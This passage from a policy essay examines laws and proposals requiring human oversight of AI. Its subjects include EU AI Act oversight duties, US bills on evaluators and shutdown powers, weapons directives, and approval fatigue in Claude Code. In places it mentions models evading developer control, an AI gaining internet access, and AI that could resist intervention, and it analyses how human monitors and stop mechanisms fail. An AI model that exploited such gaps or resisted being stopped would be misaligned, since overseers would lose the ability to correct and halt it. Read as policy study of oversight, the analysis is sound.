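| Arizona insurance | The insurer's medical director | Refusing care, using independent judgment | No penalty in the act itself |
| Illinois therapy | A licensed professional | Therapeutic conversation and decisions | Up to $10,000 per violation |
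| Illinois colleges | A qualified faculty member | Teaching a course | No penalty clause |
| Long Beach | One employee per three machines | Supervising self-checkout | Up to $1,000 per employee per day |

A licence is easy to check because the state keeps a register, but it shows only that someone is qualified to decide. The number of jobs a licensing requirement protects depends on how long the reserved task takes. A few doctors could sign thousands of refusals, but each therapist can hold only a limited number of conversations.

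An inspector can check a staffing ratio by visiting the store. The ratio protects a predictable number of posts as long as the store keeps its self-checkouts running, but at least four Albertsons Companies stores in the Long Beach area shut theirs. Customers there must now go to a cashier, so the rule may have protected more work than the ratio required, though it made shopping less convenient.

Laws that require a person to use judgment come closest to requiring meaningful control, but they are the hardest to enforce. California's law is probably the best of these because it requires a licensed clinician to consider specific material, which leaves evidence. New York's law protects a clerk who retypes forms as firmly as a caseworker who decides whether a family gets help, because it does not distinguish duties that need judgment from those that don't.

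Whether a law mentions AI could also affect how long it lasts. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them. Congress has not passed such a law. Illinois's therapy act would be an obvious target. Arizona's insurance law may be less exposed because it regulates how a medical director decides, whatever the source of the advice. New York's law would probably survive because the order excluded states' own use of AI from the proposed override.

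In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

### Protecting the public or an occupation

California's insurance law looks most like protection of the public. It restricts automated refusals, which can hurt patients, but lets insurers automate approvals. A law designed mainly to create work for doctors would have reserved both decisions for them. The California Medical Association supported the law, and doctors benefit when insurers pay for the care they order, but their patients usually benefit too.

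There is a good public-interest argument for Illinois's therapy act as well. Its stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, and it lets clergy and peer supporters keep helping people without a therapist's licence. But it gives an AI system no way to qualify, however good the evidence that it is safe. The federal train crew rule lets a railroad try to prove that a one-person crew is as safe as a two-person crew. Someone who cannot afford a therapist may reasonably ask why Illinois doesn't offer a similar route.

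New York's law fits the occupational reading much better. The job protections entered the original bill three days before it passed, and they outlasted the rules on human review. The union for staff at the City University of New York reported working with NYSUT, the state teachers' union, on the wording of the 2025 expansion. CSEA's *Legislative Victory* (2026) presents the law to members as protection against displacement.

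Despite this history, the unions may have cared about more than jobs. NYSUT (2025) also argued that AI should not be the sole decision-maker for services and public aid, and the public record does not show who wanted the review rules removed. The surviving law may still help applicants indirectly, because an agency whose caseworkers now decide benefit claims cannot simply transfer those decisions to AI. But it does not require the caseworkers to check the AI's advice, and employees have a clearer reason to enforce it than applicants do.

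The sponsors of Illinois's college law cited both jobs and education. Senator Mike Porfirio wanted to "protect the jobs of our teachers, and secure a legitimate education", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Porfirio works to shield students, teachers from artificial intelligence instructors*. These aims overlap if students learn more from a teacher who knows them, but they would conflict if an AI tutor taught some subjects better.

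Supporters of the staffing rule in Long Beach presented it as a way to reduce theft. Modica had found no local data linking self-checkout to rising theft, and reports of petty theft were down 11.1 per cent from the same months of the previous year. The grocers' association says most stores discourage staff from confronting thieves. An attendant may still deter theft by standing nearby, and can help customers when a machine stops working. As Modica noted, no standard reporting system separates stores by how they staff their checkouts, so ordinary crime figures will not show whether attendants reduce theft.

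## Human oversight requirements for advanced AI, 2024–2026

California's insurance law and Illinois's therapy law reserve particular tasks for people. Governments have also begun to write broader rules that let AI do a task but require a person to oversee it. The EU has passed the most detailed of these rules, and Congress is considering several. The United States and China have made looser commitments about weapons.

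### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what the AI is for. It covers software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, for example, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. It does not require a person to approve each result. Instead, the company that makes the system, the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. In the text that the European Commission publishes, those people must be able to:

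- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Providers only have to make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate", and they can comply by building an override button, even if nobody uses it. The item about automation bias is probably the weakest, since a provider might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning. Such a warning did not help in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues.

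The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign human overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough time for each case, but the article sets no minimum. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think normal use could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If those logs record how long each case stayed open, an inspector could use them to look for reviews as short as Cigna's.

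Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 40 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match only 16 per cent of the time. If they look at the same blurred picture under the same "match found" label, that could rise to nearly 40 per cent.

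The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An officer watching a suspect board a train could fairly object to waiting for a colleague, but police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this software, and a false match can lead to an arrest. When police search recorded footage, they still must not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on" the output. This wording has the same problem as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR.

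No company has to follow these rules yet. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). They will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

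Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Article 14 covers such a model only when someone uses it in a high-risk system, so a programmer's AI assistant normally falls outside it.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Under the AI Act, overseers work for the organisation that chose to use the system. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

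The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. How much control people kept would depend on the level CAISI chose, which could require a researcher to approve each experiment or only to read a weekly summary.

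In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check AI companies' work. But the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's official website.

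Two other bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Even so, Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft the AI company Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

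A July summary of that bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) shows how a reference to human oversight can backfire. The bill defined catastrophic risk to include a model causing very great harm by "engaging in conduct without meaningful human oversight" that amounted to a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion. A developer could then argue that an incident did not qualify because an employee was overseeing the model. The same incentive leads companies to add a token reviewer under Article 22. Other parts of the definition would still cover some of these cases, such as those where a model evaded its developer's control, and Trahan has since revised the bill.

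None of the three bills is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the power to issue emergency halt orders would begin almost immediately.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was revised in 2023. The revised version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. This flexibility makes sense because a ship's defensive gun may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve the shots. In that case, people exercise judgment by deciding when to switch the gun on.

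In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

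"Involved" sets an even lower standard than "meaningful". An officer who approves a list of 100 targets in one minute is involved in the decision about each of them. The two countries would also find it hard to check on each other. An inspector can count missiles, but the evidence that a person considered a strike is in software and records that neither military is likely to show the other.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

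Anthropic's contracts allowed the Pentagon to use its AI, Claude, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen calls this unprecedented against an American company.

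The Pentagon had acted against Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged it in two courts. A judge blocked one designation in August, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and a government lawyer said the department intended to stop by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

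On 25 September a divided appeals court upheld the other exclusion (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges had to decide whether the Pentagon had grounds to see a national-security risk, not whether a weapon should need a human decision. In October, seventeen former officials asked the court to reconsider its decision (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

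The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should decide which lawful missions a product may serve, because voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a supplier that restricts its product's use. Commanders also need to know that a system will stay available during a war. Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The law does not clearly forbid such weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directive, but it could not change the contract without Anthropic's consent.

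In practice, the contract protected human control only as long as the Pentagon was willing to accept its terms in order to use Claude. Anthropic would also have struggled to detect a breach. One of its executives testified that Claude ran on an isolated military system that the company could not access remotely, so Anthropic could not see what operators did or switch the model off.

### The mandates and the five conditions

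The table shows how well the three most detailed mandates meet the conditions of meaningful control. The SAFE AI Act column covers only the government evaluators, because CAISI would decide later what a company's own overseers will need.

| Condition | EU AI Act | SAFE AI Act draft | US weapons directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Good: overseers must be able to understand the system and interpret its output | Good: evaluators work inside the company and test the models | Fair: displays must be clear and show the system's status |
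| Time | Weak: no minimum | Fair: testing comes before use, but deadlines could be tight | Weak: no minimum for a decision |
| Skill | Good: competence and training | Uncertain: depends on whom the government can recruit | Good: trained operators |
| Authority | Good: override and stop | Good: the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Good: commanders control the weapon's use |
| Freedom from penalty | Missing | Good: evaluators work for the government | Missing |

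The leaders' statements and Anthropic's contract limits would score badly on every row, because they give the human a role without specifying what that person needs.

Only the SAFE AI Act draft does much to prevent overseers from being penalized for overriding a system, by changing who employs them. A bank employee who overrides a credit system too often can lose a bonus, and a soldier who keeps rejecting a targeting system's advice may have to explain this to a superior. The EU AI Act could have protected overseers from such penalties, as the Platform Work Directive does.

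### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running commands on a computer. Developers of agents often let people approve each action before it happens, which is an almost pure decision guarantee. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to work this way by default. But the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" without paying close attention.

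Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to run commands or take similar actions. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users approved requests without checking them. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

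The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had the authority to refuse, and the danger was visible in the text, but they seem to have lost attention, which Sterz and colleagues treat as part of self-control.

Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI classifier, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. That month, the company made it the default in place of individual approvals. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because customers get more from an agent that works without interruption. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code.

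Data from real use support the company's conclusion less firmly, because people who chose the automatic checker may have been doing different work from those who approved actions manually. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the checker.

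The experiment suggests that keeping human review alongside the classifier would add little. The testers caught six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. That is well below their overall rate, so people and software seem to have overlooked many of the same commands.

Suppose 1,000 developers each receive 100 approval requests a day, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. At the rates in the experiment, the classifier would let through about one dangerous command a day. Human approval would catch one more every two and a half weeks. If each request took five seconds to approve, each catch would take about 2,400 hours of work. At $100 an hour, the human check would be worth having only if the average command it caught would have done more than about $240,000 of damage.

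This restates the break-even result, in which a fixed reviewer adds less as the system improves. Deleting a company's main database could easily do that much damage, so the calculation supports asking people about a few severe actions and leaving the rest to the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users were much more willing to disagree when the agent showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. Some rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but a plan gives the reviewer a few substantial choices to consider before they have clicked "approve" 50 times.

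### Work the overseer cannot judge

A programmer can read the command in a permission request, but no one in the organisation using an AI can understand some of its output. If a model redesigns the control software of a chemical plant, the plant's engineers may be unable to follow why the new version works better. They can test it, but they may not know which rare situations to test. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that performs better than they do, which is discouraging for anyone asked to check such a system.

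In a few fields a reviewer can check the result without following all the work. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, so a person only has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. No such test exists for a company's business strategy or a government's economic policy. A second AI could criticise the first, but the human would then have to trust the second, and the two might share faults.

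The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

### A required human as a brake

Someone who accepts all this evidence can still want to require a human, because having a person approve each step slows the system down. The delay gives others time to notice a problem, even if the approver is a poor judge. If a laboratory's 200 researchers can each approve 20 experiments a day, its AI can run at most 4,000 a day, however many it could design.

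That limit disappears if the researchers approve experiments in batches. If speed is the danger, the law would do better to limit speed directly. The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI do this by requiring companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities.

Supporters also want a named person to bear responsibility, since people tend to take more care over decisions they may have to defend. But an employee who approves 2,000 agent actions a day is in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The draft handles this better than a signature requirement would, because it makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the company has to pay whether or not an employee approved the action, it gains little by hiring someone just to give approval.

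### Testing the overseers first

Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, a company would have to show that human oversight works before relying on it, and an outside body would then review the evidence. Anthropic's experiment is close to the first step. The company tested its human check on more than a thousand people, found that it failed, and replaced it. But Anthropic chose the test and judged the results itself, and it didn't need a public body's approval to make the change.

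Government evaluators or outside auditors could supply the missing step. A White House task force has given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

Green was considering systems that a government agency might use for years. AI developers may replace a model within months, so a careful study of its overseers could be out of date before it is finished. A regulator could instead require continuous testing of overseers with planted errors, a method that would carry over from one model to the next. The evaluators also need checking, because a small government team that depends on a company for its information could end up approving every model it sees.

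### Power to stop the system

A person who cannot judge each action may still be able to stop everything when something goes wrong. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can cut off a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days that autumn, after a research model gained limited internet access.

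One person with a stop button can oversee many tasks without understanding every step. But that person has to notice a problem first, and a fast system can do a lot in the meantime. If 1,000 copies of an agent each take two actions a second, they will take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds. Stopping an expensive training run over a false alarm could also damage someone's career, so the person with the stop button needs more protection from being penalized than a programmer who rejects one command.

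Representative Ted Lieu wants the federal government to have clear power to shut down rogue models. His bill followed the disclosure of an autonomous hack involving OpenAI's models, according to an article from his office. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". A reliable way to stop AI would make it safer to let it do more. But an order to a developer cannot stop copies that other people run on their own computers. A sudden stop can also be unsafe. It could cause a blackout if the AI controls part of a power grid, for example, which is why the AI Act's requirement of a "safe state" matters.

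A conductor who distrusts a train's computer can climb down and turn a brake wheel, which works whatever the software is doing. An AI overseer, by contrast, usually watches the system on a screen and stops it by sending a command through other software. If a fault affects the screen or that software, the overseer may have no independent way to act. Lieu also warns that powerful AI could "resist human intervention".

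The closest equivalent to a hand brake would be a switch that cuts the power or the network connection without going through any computer the AI can reach. The overseer would also need records the AI could not alter. Engineers can build both into a data centre, but a rule that only requires a person on duty does not require either safeguard.

### When institutions no longer need people

The proposals so far assume that companies and governments will want people to stay in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions this, arguing that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that relies on soldiers cannot carry out orders that most of them would refuse.

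If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its money from AI companies and keep order with machines, so it would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each organisation would replace people because AI was cheaper or because its competitors had done so, and the effects would reinforce one another. For example, people with less economic power would find it harder to win laws that protected them.

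One objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. Citizens could also own shares in AI companies. These are reasons to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but they may not justify complacency. Today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen how well votes and property rights hold up in a country that needs almost no human labour.

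Guaranteed posts can keep people employed without preserving their influence, which came from the harm employers suffered when workers stopped working. If a law made companies employ ten million people to approve AI output, unemployment would stay low. But if the machines could carry on when all ten million walked out, those jobs would provide an income and very little power. The employment figures would then hide the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

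The legal requirement would give those ten million people some power if the machines had to stop whenever those people stopped working. Arkansas's legislators foresaw this and suspended the penalties in their crew law during strikes. But such a law depends on the political influence it is supposed to protect, because a government that no longer needed workers could repeal it. New York's legislature removed a review requirement from the LOADinG Act only two months after the governor signed the act.

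A smaller set of posts could do more by giving people the power to refuse. A law could require a person's agreement before an eviction, an arrest or a military strike goes ahead, and could protect anyone who refuses. Technical locks would have to prevent the system from acting without that agreement. The power to refuse should also be spread among many people. If two officials could approve every eviction in a country, a government could get its way by replacing both of them, whereas replacing several thousand local judges would be slow and hard to hide. These posts would make government slower and more expensive, and they would not provide an income for the many people who did not hold one.
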